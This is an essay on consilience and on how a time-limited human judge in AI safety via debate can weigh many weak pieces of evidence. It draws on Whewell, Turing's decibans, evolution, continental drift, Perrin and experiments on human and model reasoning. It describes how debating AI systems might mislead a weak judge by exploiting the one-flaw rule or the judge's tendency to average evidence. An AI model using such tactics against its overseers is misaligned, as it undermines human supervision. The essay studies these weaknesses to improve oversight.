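# Judging Converging Evidence with Limited Time: Consilience and AI Debate

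## What is hard about judging many weak pieces of evidence?

Consilience is the support that a conclusion gains when findings from different kinds of facts agree on it. Evolution and continental drift are the textbook examples. Someone with enough time can go through all such evidence and form a view of the whole, but the judge in AI safety via debate has little time and must decide after seeing a fraction of it. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems in which two of them argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge, ultimately a person, picks the winner. If the right answer rests on two hundred modest findings and the judge has time for ten, that answer may lose.

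### Whewell's consilience

The term "consilience" comes from William Whewell (1794–1866), a Cambridge polymath. His *The Philosophy of the Inductive Sciences* (1840) distinguishes two ways a hypothesis can succeed. The first is to predict new facts of the same kind as those that suggested it. Whewell counted such predictions in a hypothesis's favour, but he knew they could badly mislead. The ancient theory of epicycles, in which the planets move on circles whose centres circle the earth, predicted eclipses correctly even though it was false.

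William Whewell thought a hypothesis had much stronger evidence when it explained "cases of a kind different from those which were contemplated" in forming it. He called this the "Consilience of Inductions", a jumping together of conclusions from separate classes of facts. His model case was Newton's theory of gravitation. Astronomers had inferred universal gravitation from the small disturbances that the sun, moon and planets cause in one another's motions. The same force then accounted for the precession of the equinoxes, a slow shift that had seemed unrelated. Whewell also used an example from optics. Thomas Young calculated the wavelength of light from the fringes at the edges of shadows, and the result nearly matched his earlier figure from the colours of thin plates. Newton's rival hypothesis, that light goes through alternating "fits" of easy transmission and easy reflection, fitted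 the thin plates, for which he had devised it, but did not explain the fringes.

*Hypothesis and Consilience*, by Coko, describes the reasoning behind consilience as a no-coincidence argument, on which a false hypothesis could fit several classes of facts only by an improbable accident. Many nineteenth-century philosophers reasoned this way. Whewell went further and said that no accident could produce such a fit, and he knew of no consilient hypothesis that had turned out false. His claim was too strong, because general relativity has since replaced Newton's law, though the law remains a very good approximation. It is safer to say that such an accident is improbable, but that leaves open how improbable it is.

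Whewell also wanted a theory to explain new facts without ad hoc changes, a test that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Whewell* discusses as coherence. Chemists who believed that burning bodies gave off a substance called phlogiston could explain why some bodies gained weight when burned only by giving phlogiston a negative weight. Evidence gives little support to a theory that its defenders could have adjusted to fit any result.

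Later writers use "consilience" more loosely than Whewell did, and his notion differs considerably from theirs, according to *Whewell's Consilience of Inductions* (2022). In the loose sense, now the usual one, consilience means that several lines of evidence, each a body of findings of one kind, support the same conclusion. No one needs to have framed the hypothesis for one class of facts and then found that it covered another.

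### Putting numbers on weak evidence

Probability theory gives a way to state what each finding is worth. Start with the prior odds, the odds on a claim before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio of a finding is the number of times more probable that finding is if the claim is true than if it is false. To update on the finding, multiply the odds by the ratio. With several findings, and under a condition that comes below, multiply by each in turn:

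posterior odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper made public only decades later, Alan Turing (2015) considers whether a man died of heart failure, given that he died in bed, his father died of heart failure and his bedroom was on the ground floor. In Turing's made-up figures, two-thirds of heart-failure victims die in bed, compared with a quarter of other people, which gives a ratio of 8/3. The ratio is 2.4 for the father's death and 10 for the bedroom. Together, the three ratios multiply the odds of heart failure by 64, so prior odds of 1 to 4 would become 16 to 1.

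Turing preferred to add the logarithms of likelihood ratios rather than multiply the ratios themselves. The logarithm of a finding's likelihood ratio is its weight. He measured weight in decibans, and ten decibans multiply the odds by ten. The man's death in bed has a weight of 4.3 decibans, his father's death 3.8 and the bedroom 10, for a total of 18.1.

We can add the decibans from separate findings only if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one finding tells us nothing more about another. Turing assumed this both for men who died of heart failure and for men who did not. But if people with a family history of heart disease tend to move their beds downstairs, the ground-floor bedroom partly repeats the evidence from the father's death, and adding the full 10 decibans counts the overlap twice.

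The condition also explains why Whewell was right to rank repetition below consilience. Suppose the epicycle theory is false but has been fitted closely to past eclipses. After it has predicted ninety-nine eclipses, its success with the hundredth is almost certain, so that success adds hardly any weight. A finding of another kind, which the theory was not fitted to, can still add a lot.

Suppose a claim starts at even odds and has 20 conditionally independent findings in its favour, each with a likelihood ratio of only 1.5.

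| Findings read | Total weight (decibans) | Odds on the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 8.8 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 10 | 17.6 | 58 to 1 | 98.3% |
| 20 | 35.2 | 3,325 to 1 | 99.97% |

A judge who reads five of the twenty findings reaches 88% confidence in the claim, which is correct given what the judge has read. That leaves roughly a one in nine chance that the claim is false, compared with about one in 3,300 given all twenty findings. The other fifteen findings can't affect the judge's confidence unless the judge trusts someone's word about them.

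Reading only part of the evidence can change the verdict. Suppose there is also one striking finding against the claim, ten times more probable if the claim is false than if it is true. Someone who has read everything still puts the odds at about 330 to 1 in favor of the claim. A judge who has read only the striking finding and five of the weak ones gives the claim a 43% probability, and so picks the wrong answer.

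### Debate, and its judge

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, originally proposed AI debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions whose answers people can neither produce nor check unaided. Two AI agents see a question, and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge then reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the agents for winning, and the game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but the case that matters is when they disagree.

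Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and the debate follows a single path through it, so the judge never hears about beaches or average temperatures. If both agents are strong, each will have chosen its best arguments, so the result is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better. This depends on the hypothesis that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say needs to be tested.

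The judge is weaker than the debaters by design, because debate is meant to supervise systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the current example of an AI agent that has carried out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many small choices, any of which might be wrong, so even an expert would struggle to judge the finished work directly.

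The judge also has limited time and can read only so much. Irving and colleagues expected that having humans judge every debate would take too much time, and suggested training a model to predict the human verdict in most debates. They also expected some questions to involve more material than anyone could look at, such as a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky, so the debaters would reveal small parts of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits of the debate that the judge must inspect.

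Irving and colleagues tested how well a judge could identify handwritten digits from very little evidence. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar, who had to commit in advance to a wrong digit, took turns choosing three pixels each, the true digit won on 88.9% of the images. So a judge who sees very little can still do well when opponents choose what to reveal. But a single well-placed pixel can count heavily against a digit, and none of the twenty findings above is that strong on its own.

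### Chains and accumulations

Irving and colleagues let a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent gave. Without this rule, debates could not stay short. The rule suits reasoning in which every step has to hold. In 1868, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared such reasoning to a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link. He recommended that philosophers build something more like a cable, whose fibres may be very slender as long as they are numerous and closely connected. Haack's *From the Chain to the Cable* (2020) takes its title from this contrast.

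In a chain of 20 independent steps, each 95% certain, the probability that all of them hold is only about 36%, and a single false step defeats the argument. If someone finds that step and points to it, the judge can use the whole budget to check it and settle the debate. By contrast, discrediting one of the 20 weak findings lowers the odds from 3,325 to 1 to about 2,217 to 1, which should not change anyone's mind. An opponent would have to discredit eight of them to bring the odds below 150 to 1.

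This makes it hard for a judge with little time to decide correctly. The debater defending the true claim has no decisive finding to show, and the opponent can truthfully call each finding weak, since a ratio of 1.5 means that the finding would turn up two-thirds as often if the claim were false as it would if the claim were true. On one scale in common use among statisticians, ratios between 1 and 3 are "not worth more than a bare mention", and ratios above 150 are very strong evidence. Each of the twenty ratios falls in the lowest band, but their product is far into the highest. The opponent can make the same accurate complaint about all twenty findings without reducing the total, but a judge who hears it five times and then has to decide may well conclude that the case is weak. And if one of the findings really is mistaken, a judge who follows the one-flaw rule will reject a claim that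 the other nineteen amply support.

Li and colleagues express the contrast through the aggregation rule, the agreed rule that turns verdicts on smaller claims into a verdict on the main one. If all the smaller claims must be true, one error is enough to defeat the main claim. If the rule is a majority vote over the published papers on a question, and two-thirds of them support the claim, a few bad papers don't change the result. But an accumulation can also be fragile, because if only 50 of 99 papers support the claim, an error in one of those 50 reverses the result.

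In 2018, Irving and colleagues called the one-flaw rule "subtle" for arguments that combine several weak sources of evidence into a strong one. They suggested that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if its defender had overstated it. Once a debater has claimed a ratio of only 1.5, the opponent can't object merely that the evidence is weak, and has to argue for a lower number. But the judge still has to combine the numbers, and people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge, as Irving and colleagues warned.

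Two of the three main aids researchers can offer such a judge are recursion and cross-examination. In recursion, the debaters move from the main claim to a single disputed subclaim, then to a disputed part of that, until they reach something small enough for the judge to decide directly. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that OpenAI used an explicit recursive structure in its early debates between people, mostly on counterintuitive physics questions, partly to save the judge effort. In cross-examination, a debater questions its opponent, or an earlier copy of its opponent, and quotes the answers to the judge.

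The remaining aid is a summary, which Irving and colleagues described in their 2018 paper after acknowledging that many judgments require combining several lines of evidence, while a debate explores only one. One debater would summarise all the evidence, and the other could challenge any part of the summary, until the dispute narrowed to a single consideration. Irving and colleagues wrote that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition. The weights of conditionally independent findings add, so the twenty findings are a favourable case, provided the judge can settle the weight of any one of them. Irving and colleagues did not know whether the procedure gives the right answer when the evidence combines in a more complicated way.

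## Did evolution and continental drift win by accumulated evidence?

Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) won most British naturalists over to common descent, the claim that living things share ancestors, within about ten years and without a single decisive test. Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, had a comparable spread of evidence for continental drift by the 1920s, but most geologists rejected it until the late 1960s, when several predictions about the sea floor came true. Evolution therefore fits the usual account of consilience much better than drift does. Most geologists remained unconvinced by the converging evidence for forty years, even though they had far more time to weigh it than any debate judge has.

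### Darwin's classes of facts

Darwin called the *Origin* "one long argument". After setting out natural selection, he went through several classes of facts that made little sense if each species had a separate origin. A continent's extinct animals resemble its living ones. Galápagos animals resemble South American ones and Cape Verde animals resemble African ones, although the two island groups have similar climates and volcanic soil. Remote islands have native bats but hardly any other native land mammals. A human hand, a porpoise's paddle and a bat's wing contain the same bones in the same order. Unborn calves have upper front teeth that never cut through the gum.

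In the sixth edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872), Darwin gave the no-coincidence argument almost in Whewell's form. He wrote that "it can hardly be supposed that a false theory would explain" so many large classes of facts so well. Critics had called this way of arguing unsafe, and Darwin replied that people use it to judge everyday events.

Darwin also saw that some resemblances are much stronger evidence of common ancestry than others. Whales and fish have similar shapes, but that shape helps anything that swims, so we would expect the similarity whether or not they had a recent common ancestor, and its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A tooth that never comes through the gum does nothing for the calf, and it is hard to explain unless the calf's ancestors used theirs. A few such facts can outweigh a long list of useful similarities, so Darwin's case was stronger than a collection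 of equally weak findings.

By Hull, Tessner and Diamond's count in *Planck's Principle* (1978), about three-quarters of British scientists had accepted the evolution of species by 1869. The scientists' age made little difference, contrary to the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die. The medical-humanities journal Hektoen International describes a study of this kind that followed the written opinions of 78 scientists over the same decade. Most of those who came to accept evolution had changed their minds. Whewell, who had given consilience its name, never changed his before he died in 1866.

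Natural selection took far longer to win acceptance. According to ABC-CLIO's *Introducing "The Trial of the Century"*, most biologists accepted evolution by the 1920s but still argued about how it happened, and some had lost faith in natural selection altogether. Most came to regard it as the main cause of adaptation only in the 1930s and 1940s, after mathematical work combined it with Mendel's laws of inheritance.

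Darwin had argued for both claims in the same book, using largely the same facts. But if species had changed because parents passed on characteristics acquired during their lives, as Lamarck had proposed, island animals would still resemble those of the nearest mainland and calves would still have useless teeth. Those facts were strong evidence against separate creation but hardly any evidence against Lamarck's theory. Converging evidence supports a claim over a rival only if the evidence would be less probable under the rival.

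The effect of accumulated evidence also depends on who reads it. Darwin's first readers included many naturalists who had spent years studying barnacles, beetles or fossils and already knew much of the evidence he was asking them to reinterpret. His case did less well outside that circle. The historian Ronald Numbers points out that while the educated elite of the late Victorian period generally accepted evolution, most Americans continued to believe in special creation.

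### Wegener's torn newspaper

Wegener proposed continental drift in 1912 and kept adding to the evidence until shortly before his death in 1930. The coasts of Africa and South America fit together. Fossils of the freshwater reptile *Mesosaurus* and the plant *Glossopteris* are found on continents that now lie thousands of kilometres apart. Glaciers once covered parts of South America, southern Africa, India and Australia. Related groups of earthworms, which can't usually cross a sea, live on both sides of the Atlantic.

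Wegener compared his method to putting a torn newspaper back together. We match the edges of the pieces, then check whether the lines of print run across the tear. If they do, "there is nothing left but to conclude" that the pieces belong together (translation from NASA Earth Observatory's *Alfred Wegener (1880-1930)*). A longer version of the passage, quoted in Droboth (2020), adds that a single line of print would already make the fit probable, and that with *n* lines this probability "is raised to the nth power". Taken literally, that is backwards, since raising a probability to a power makes it smaller. Each additional matching line makes a coincidence less likely, and so makes the fit more probable.

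Wegener (1920), in the second edition of *Die Entstehung der Kontinente und Ozeane*, calculated the odds in favour of continental drift. The folded mountains at the southern tip of Africa run east to west, and in his reconstruction they meet mountains of the same age and structure south of Buenos Aires. If the continuation could have lain anywhere along 2,000 kilometres of the opposite coast, and that coast is divided into ten equal stretches, the chance that it falls in the right one by accident is 1 in 10. Wegener counted six such matches along the Atlantic, including three older mountain belts and the edge of the ice-age moraines. He multiplied the chances to get one in a million and concluded that one could bet 999,999 to 1 on drift, though he acknowledged that the figure might seem exaggerated.

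If drift makes each match certain, each has a likelihood ratio of 10, or a weight of 10 decibans, and the six together have a weight of 60. Wegener treated the resulting million as the odds on drift, but it is the factor by which the matches raise those odds. A geologist who started at a million to one against drift would end at even odds. Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the matches are conditionally independent, but whatever else might have lined up one pair of mountain belts could have lined up their neighbours too. Wegener also counted only matches, so a reader who didn't know the geology could not tell whether there were places where the features failed to line up.

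Wegener also wanted a decisive test. In his first edition he called the changing difference in longitude across the Atlantic the *experimentum crucis*, the crucial experiment. By 1920 he had reported that measurements between Europe and North America did not confirm it, but he mistakenly thought that those for Greenland had done so brilliantly. He calculated that Greenland and Scandinavia were separating by 11 metres a year, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Alfred Wegener's Arguments for Plate Tectonics*, when the true figure is about 2.5 centimetres. His theory was right even though the measurement he had chosen in advance as decisive was wrong by a factor of more than 400.

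### Geologists who had the same facts

Most specialists already agreed that land had once connected the southern continents. In the third edition of *Kontinente und Ozeane*, Wegener (1922) used a tally by the palaeogeographer Theodor Arldt, who had counted the votes for and against each connection in each geological period from the writings and maps of twenty specialists. Wegener explained that each specialist tended to generalise from a narrow field, and that a vote gave a broader view. This was a majority rule of the kind that Li and colleagues now discuss for AI debate, though Wegener set aside the "no" votes on Antarctica because they mostly reflected how little anyone knew about it.

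The vote clearly favoured an old connection between Africa and South America. It did little to support drift, because most of the voters explained the connection by land bridges that had since sunk. Two of the twenty voters, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, became leading American opponents of drift. Wegener admitted that believers in sunken continents cited the same fossils and animals as evidence for their own view. So a large part of his evidence made a connection more likely but barely helped to decide between drift and land bridges.

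Wegener did have findings that favoured drift over sunken land bridges. Continents are made of lighter rock than the ocean floor and float on what lies beneath, so a continent-sized bridge could not simply sink. The places where *Glossopteris* grew are now too far apart in latitude to have shared a climate. And a land bridge thousands of kilometres wide would not explain why the mountains of Buenos Aires lie exactly where they should if the continents had once fitted together.

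In the early 1930s Schuchert and Willis gave up the broad land bridges and proposed instead that narrow ones, like the isthmus of Panama, had risen and then subsided. In *Continental Drift*, a short history of the dispute, Oreskes calls this plainly ad hoc, since the only evidence for the vanished isthmuses was the fossils they were meant to explain. The idea was still popular, and in North America it made the fossil evidence for drift much less persuasive. In 1937 the South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a far fuller comparison of the continents, but it had little effect in North America.

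Many accounts, including Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents*, say that scientists cemented the consensus against continental drift at a 1926 symposium of the American Association of Petroleum Geologists in New York. Krill's *Fixists vs. Mobilists in the Geology Contest of the Century, 1844-1969* (2011) reprints the abstracts of the fifteen papers in the published volume. In one of them, the palaeontologist Edward Berry accused Wegener of "a selective search through the literature for corroborative evidence". Another contributor, Rollin Chamberlin, reported a colleague's complaint that accepting drift would mean forgetting seventy years of geology and starting again, which was a fairly reasonable argument for giving drift low prior odds.

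*American Intransigence* (2007) disputes the symposium's importance. It maintains that American geologists had argued about drift at length before 1926, and that the papers read in New York were not good enough to justify rejecting every version of the idea.

Trefil gives two main objections that led people with the same facts to reject continental drift. Nobody could think of a force able to move continents, and it was doubtful whether the data supported Wegener. Oreskes thinks the first objection is a myth. Geologists debated several mechanisms, and by about 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes had proposed that heat from radioactivity drives slow currents in the rock beneath the continents, which is close to the modern view. She attributes American geologists' rejection of drift to their earlier commitments. They prized weighing several hypotheses at once, and Wegener seemed to have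 started with his answer. Their own successful model of how the crust floats appeared to rule drift out. They also relied on the present as a guide to the past, and drift made the present look like one arrangement among many.

Another, simpler reason is that few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, as NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* notes, so drift answered questions they weren't studying. Much of the best evidence was in rocks they had never seen, and they knew it only through other people's summaries.

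### Stripes, cores and earthquakes

New kinds of evidence reopened the dispute in the 1950s. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals line up with the earth's field, and the angle at which they dip records how far from the equator the rock formed. For a field like that of a bar magnet at the earth's centre,

tan(dip) = 2 × tan(latitude)

so a dip of 49 degrees means a latitude of about 30. British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found that old rocks had magnetic directions that did not suit their present positions. At first this could mean either that the continents had moved or that the poles had. If only the poles had moved, though, rocks from every continent would trace the same path for them, and by the late 1950s results from India and Australia pointed to moving continents. Land bridges, wide or narrow, do nothing to explain that.

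In the early 1960s the American geologist Harry Hess proposed that new ocean floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Geophysicists were also establishing that the earth's magnetic field occasionally reverses. Frederick Vine and Drummond Matthews in Britain and Lawrence Morley in Canada independently combined the two ideas. If both are right, the sea floor should carry stripes of normal and reversed magnetism, parallel to the ridge and in the same order on each side of it. Their widths should also match the lengths of time between reversals, which other researchers were working out from lavas on land.

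The best-known confirmation is a magnetic profile that Walter Pitman and James Heirtzler published in December 1966. The research ship *Eltanin* recorded it on its nineteenth cruise, across the ridge between the Pacific and Antarctica. The two halves of the profile were nearly mirror images. Near the ridge, the stripes fitted the known reversals of the past 3.4 million years if the sea floor had moved away on each side at a steady 4.5 centimetres a year. The stripes also included a brief return to normal polarity about 900,000 years ago, which Richard Doell and Brent Dalrymple identified that same year in lavas from New Mexico.

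Lynn Sykes then tested a prediction about earthquakes. Long fractures cut across the mid-ocean ridges, and the ridge on one side of a fracture is often out of line with the ridge on the other. On the older view, the two pieces of ridge had slid apart and would still be sliding in the same direction. The Canadian geophysicist John Tuzo Wilson argued in 1965 that if new seafloor spreads from both pieces, the rocks between them must slip the opposite way. Sykes worked out the direction of slip for ten earthquakes on such fractures, and in 1967 he reported that all ten matched Wilson's prediction. Because the two views predicted opposite directions, even one well-measured earthquake had a large likelihood ratio, and the other nine mostly reduced the risk that the result was a misreading.

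Within about two years of the *Eltanin* paper, Jason Morgan, Dan McKenzie and Robert Parker had described the earth's surface as a set of rigid moving plates, and by the early 1970s plate tectonics was the unifying theory of the earth sciences. But Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift* mentions prominent American critics who were still publishing against it in 1974. Age was again a poor predictor of who would resist. One study that Hektoen International cites found that older geologists accepted the theory sooner than younger ones.

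### Accumulation or a few striking predictions?

Later work has largely confirmed the evidence for continental drift that Wegener and du Toit presented, and Oreskes concludes that a shortage of evidence was never the problem. She rejects the usual story, which Pellegrini (2019) summarises and then complicates, that Wegener was right but lacked enough evidence until the magnetic findings supplied it. The Scientist's *A Geologist Way Ahead of His Time* goes further, saying that du Toit's 1937 book had effectively proved drift, though most earth scientists didn't notice.

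In *The Validation of Continental Drift*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould also doubts that accumulated facts changed anyone's mind, but he credits theory. Geologists had explained away the old glaciers and fossils while drift was unpopular. They took the same facts as support once a new theory led them to expect moving continents.

Rachel Laudan and Larry Laudan defend the importance of prediction in *Dominance and the Disunity of Method* (1989). They argue that geologists used different standards of proof. Some thought it enough that a theory explained many different kinds of facts, so they could accept drift early. Others wanted surprising predictions that came true, and drift had none before the 1960s. Geologists agreed on the theory when it met both standards.

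The Laudans give the most convincing account of what changed people's minds. Most American geologists were unmoved by forty years of evidence from the continents, but a few years of evidence from the sea floor persuaded nearly all of them. However, evidence can support a theory without changing people's minds. Suppose a geologist starts at a million to one against drift, and the evidence from the continents and the evidence from the sea floor each multiply the odds in its favour by 10,000. After the evidence from the continents, the odds are still 100 to 1 against, and the geologist is right to remain a sceptic. After the evidence from the sea floor, they are 100 to 1 in favour. If the evidence from the sea floor had come first, the evidence from the continents would have looked decisive. People credit the finding that takes them past even odds, but it may be no stronger than the findings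 that came before.

The decisive test was really a combination of findings. A mirror-image magnetic pattern would have been a curiosity without the dated lavas. In 1966 Neil Opdyke and colleagues found the same sequence of reversals in cores of mud from the floor of the Southern Ocean. The sequence therefore appeared in lava on land, downwards through sediment and outwards across the sea floor. These are different kinds of facts, and their agreement is consilience in something close to Whewell's strict sense. It was persuasive because a reader could compare the three records directly and because there was no reason to expect them to match if the continents were fixed.

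### Thirteen routes to one number

Physics had already provided an even clearer example. Around 1900, some respected scientists, including the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald, regarded atoms as at best a useful fiction. The French physicist Jean Perrin set out to measure Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance called a mole. If molecules are real, every sound way of measuring this number must give the same answer.

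In *Les Atomes* (1913) Perrin listed estimates of Avogadro's number from about thirteen methods. Some used his own measurements of tiny grains jiggling in water. Others used the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, the spectrum of hot bodies, or the helium that radium gives off. The estimates all lay between roughly 6.0 and 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

We can estimate how surprising this agreement would be if there were nothing to count. Suppose, in the sceptic's favour, that each method would still give a figure within the same factor of ten, with every part of that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The observed figures span about a tenth of that range. The chance of thirteen independent figures falling so close together is less than one in a hundred billion. Not all thirteen were independent, since several relied on the same theory of Brownian motion,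 but even for five independent figures the chance would be only about 1 in 2,500.

Ostwald announced his conversion in 1909, before Perrin had finished the list. Perrin's readers could follow the whole argument from one column of figures, because every method gave a result in the same unit. Fossils, moraines and mountain belts have no common unit, so a reader of Wegener had to decide how much weight to give each before combining them. But Perrin's column was persuasive only to readers who trusted the figures. An outsider could see in a minute that they agreed, but would have needed years of physics to check that Perrin had obtained them honestly.

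### What the scientists had and a debate judge lacks

The closest thing to an AI debate in this history is the 1926 symposium, where advocates on both sides had limited time to present their case to an audience that could not check most of it. Continental drift came out of it badly, although it was the true position. The comparison is unfair to debate in one respect, since many of the speakers and much of the audience had already made up their minds. But even an impartial judge with only an afternoon would have heard that each match across the Atlantic was open to question, that Wegener had chosen his evidence selectively, and that land bridges explained the fossils equally well. The first two objections were partly true, and the third was true of much of the evidence.

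Geologists got continental drift wrong in 1926 but had another forty years to correct the mistake, whereas a debate judge has to give a verdict at the end of the exchange. The geologists could also divide the reading. No one had to master earthworms, magnetism and seismology, because specialists in each field checked one another's work and everyone else relied on the results that held up. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* quotes Oreskes as crediting more than two dozen scientists with the key work on plate tectonics. A single judge has to take most of that checking on trust from debaters who are each trying to win.

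Above all, geologists could collect new evidence. Marine geologists were very rare just after the Second World War, as the geologist John Milsom points out, and most geologists worked on the continents. Then the United States Navy paid for military surveys of the sea floor, and governments set up a worldwide network of seismographs, largely to detect nuclear tests. Those programmes produced the magnetic profiles and earthquake records that settled the dispute. A judge can ask two debaters where their predictions differ and spend the limited reading time there. In 1926, that would have directed attention away from the shared fossils and towards the sinking of continents and the exact position of the mountains. But nobody had yet measured the magnetic stripes on the sea floor, so no debate format could have shown them to the judge.

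## How well do people and AI models weigh such evidence unaided?

People who see several findings that support a claim usually become more confident in it, but often by much less than the findings warrant, and many count the same evidence twice. Language models make similar mistakes, although they overreact to evidence in some tests where people underreact.

A judge can go wrong on a large body of evidence by reading too little of it, by combining it badly, or by missing that several items come from one source. In most of the experiments below, people or models saw every item, and the items were short, so lack of reading time doesn't explain the errors.

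### Chips from a bag

The psychologist Ward Edwards studied how people combine evidence by asking them about poker chips. One bag holds 700 red chips and 300 blue ones, and another holds 300 red and 700 blue. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before the next draw. Eight are red and four are blue. In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), Edwards reported that most people put the probability that this is the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%, but the correct answer is 97%.

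Each red chip has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or a weight of 3.7 decibans, and each blue chip cancels one red chip. The twelve chips therefore weigh as much as four red ones, or 14.7 decibans. Someone who answers 70% has moved by 3.7 decibans, the weight of one red chip. Edwards called this conservatism, and estimated that people need between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should.

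Conservatism does not always make a judge pick the wrong side. Suppose someone reads all twenty of the weak findings described earlier, each with a ratio of 1.5, but gives them only a quarter of their proper weight. Starting from even odds, this reader reaches 88% confidence, which is where a perfect reasoner would be after five findings. The verdict is still correct, but it can be wrong when the claim starts out seeming improbable, as continental drift did to most American geologists. If the odds are 100 to 1 against, the twenty findings should bring them to about 33 to 1 in favour, but for the conservative reader they are still 13 to 1 against.

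Edwards thought people understood each chip well enough but went wrong when combining them. He proposed that people estimate the likelihood ratio of each item and let a computer multiply the ratios. Other psychologists thought people misjudged the individual chips, or that the task was too artificial to show much. In one way the task is easier than judging fossils or clinical trials, because the ratio of every chip follows from the contents of the bags and the draws are clearly independent.

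Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley described a worse error in *The Dilution Effect* (1981). They gave people clearly relevant facts about a question, and gave some of them irrelevant facts as well. In one task, social-work students judged how likely a man was to be a child abuser. Those who also learned irrelevant details, such as that he managed a hardware store, drew weaker conclusions from the relevant facts.

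A common explanation is that people average evidence when they should add it. An irrelevant fact has a weight of zero, so it leaves a sum unchanged but lowers an average. Evidence that is relevant but weak would also lower the average. Suppose one finding is worth 10 decibans and five others are worth 1.8 each. Starting from even odds, adding them gives odds of about 76 to 1. Their average is only 3.1 decibans, or about 2 to 1, which is less than the 10 to 1 that the strong finding gives alone. A debater facing a judge who averages would do better to leave out the five weak findings, even though they are honest support for a true claim.

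Averaging also weakens an accumulated case much more than conservatism does. Twenty findings with a ratio of 1.5 each still average 1.5, so a judge who averages stays at 60% no matter how many such findings the debater presents.

### Several reports from one source

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Enke and Zimmermann tested whether people notice when evidence overlaps. Participants estimated an unknown number from several noisy signals. In one version they saw the signals separately, and in the other they saw the first signal followed by reports that each averaged it with a new one. If the first signal is 100 and the three new ones are all 200, each report reads 150. Someone who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 137.5 instead of 175, the average of the underlying signals, because this gives the first signal five-eighths of the weight rather than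 a quarter.

Many participants made this mistake, while others corrected for the overlap almost perfectly. Most could do the arithmetic but had trouble seeing that they needed to, and they did much better when Enke and Zimmermann drew their attention to the separate signals underlying the reports. This is mildly encouraging for debate, because debaters have good reason to point out when their opponent has counted the same evidence twice.

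Psychologists have found much the same with news stories and social media posts. *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, by Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, reviews this work. In a 2019 experiment by Yousif and colleagues, people read articles that cited either several experts or the same expert each time, and both sets of articles made them more confident. When Alister and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025, only 23% of participants consistently gave more credence to separate experts. The error also matters outside the laboratory. A survey of 45 blogs that deny climate science found that 80% relied on a single other blog, whose owner had published no original research on its subject.

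Connor Desai and colleagues tested whether people would notice the repetition if it became more obvious. They showed 132 people ten posts in favour of genetically modified crops and one against. For one group, each favourable post cited a different expert. For the second group, all ten cited the same expert through different news outlets. After the first four favourable posts, confidence had risen about equally in both groups, although the second group had heard from only one supporter. Confidence then kept rising in the first group and levelled off in the second. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, produced the same pattern.

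So people do eventually discount a repeated source, at least when its name is on every post. The result may overstate how well they do this, because the analysis left out participants who failed a memory test about the experts' names. When scientific papers reuse a dataset or a faulty instrument, the overlap is rarely as obvious as a repeated name.

The most favourable evidence about people comes from *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025). Its simulations showed that when people make independent and unbiased estimates, estimates that agree closely tend to be more accurate, whatever the size of the group or the spread of ability within it. Six experiments with 1,197 participants in Britain tested whether people infer accuracy from agreement when they know nothing about the question or the informants.

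In one experiment, 200 people saw sets of three or ten estimates from players of an unknown game. They then guessed what the right answer was and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.6 when the estimates were close together and 3.2 when they were scattered. Participants also rated players who agreed with each other as more competent.

Another experiment gave people a reason to distrust the agreement. Three experts predicted a stock's price. When the experts were independent, close agreement raised their rated accuracy by 1.9 points on the seven-point scale. When all three owned the stock and would profit if others believed a particular price, agreement raised it by only 0.9 points. People were right to give this agreement less credit, but they probably still gave it too much, because agreement among experts who all have a financial motive to name the same price is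 hardly evidence at all.

Participants made no such allowance for informants who had discussed the problem before answering. They were slightly more confident in these informants' estimates than in independent ones. Pfänder and colleagues point out that this may be reasonable, since groups that discuss a question often do better than people working alone.

The two sets of results are compatible. Pfänder and colleagues gave people a few numbers on one scale, which were easy to compare, much like Perrin's column of estimates of Avogadro's number. They also explicitly told participants about any conflict of interest. People recognized agreement well and reacted in the right direction to an obvious reason for doubting it. They did much worse in the experiments where they had to work out for themselves which reports overlapped.

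### Language models with up to sixteen findings

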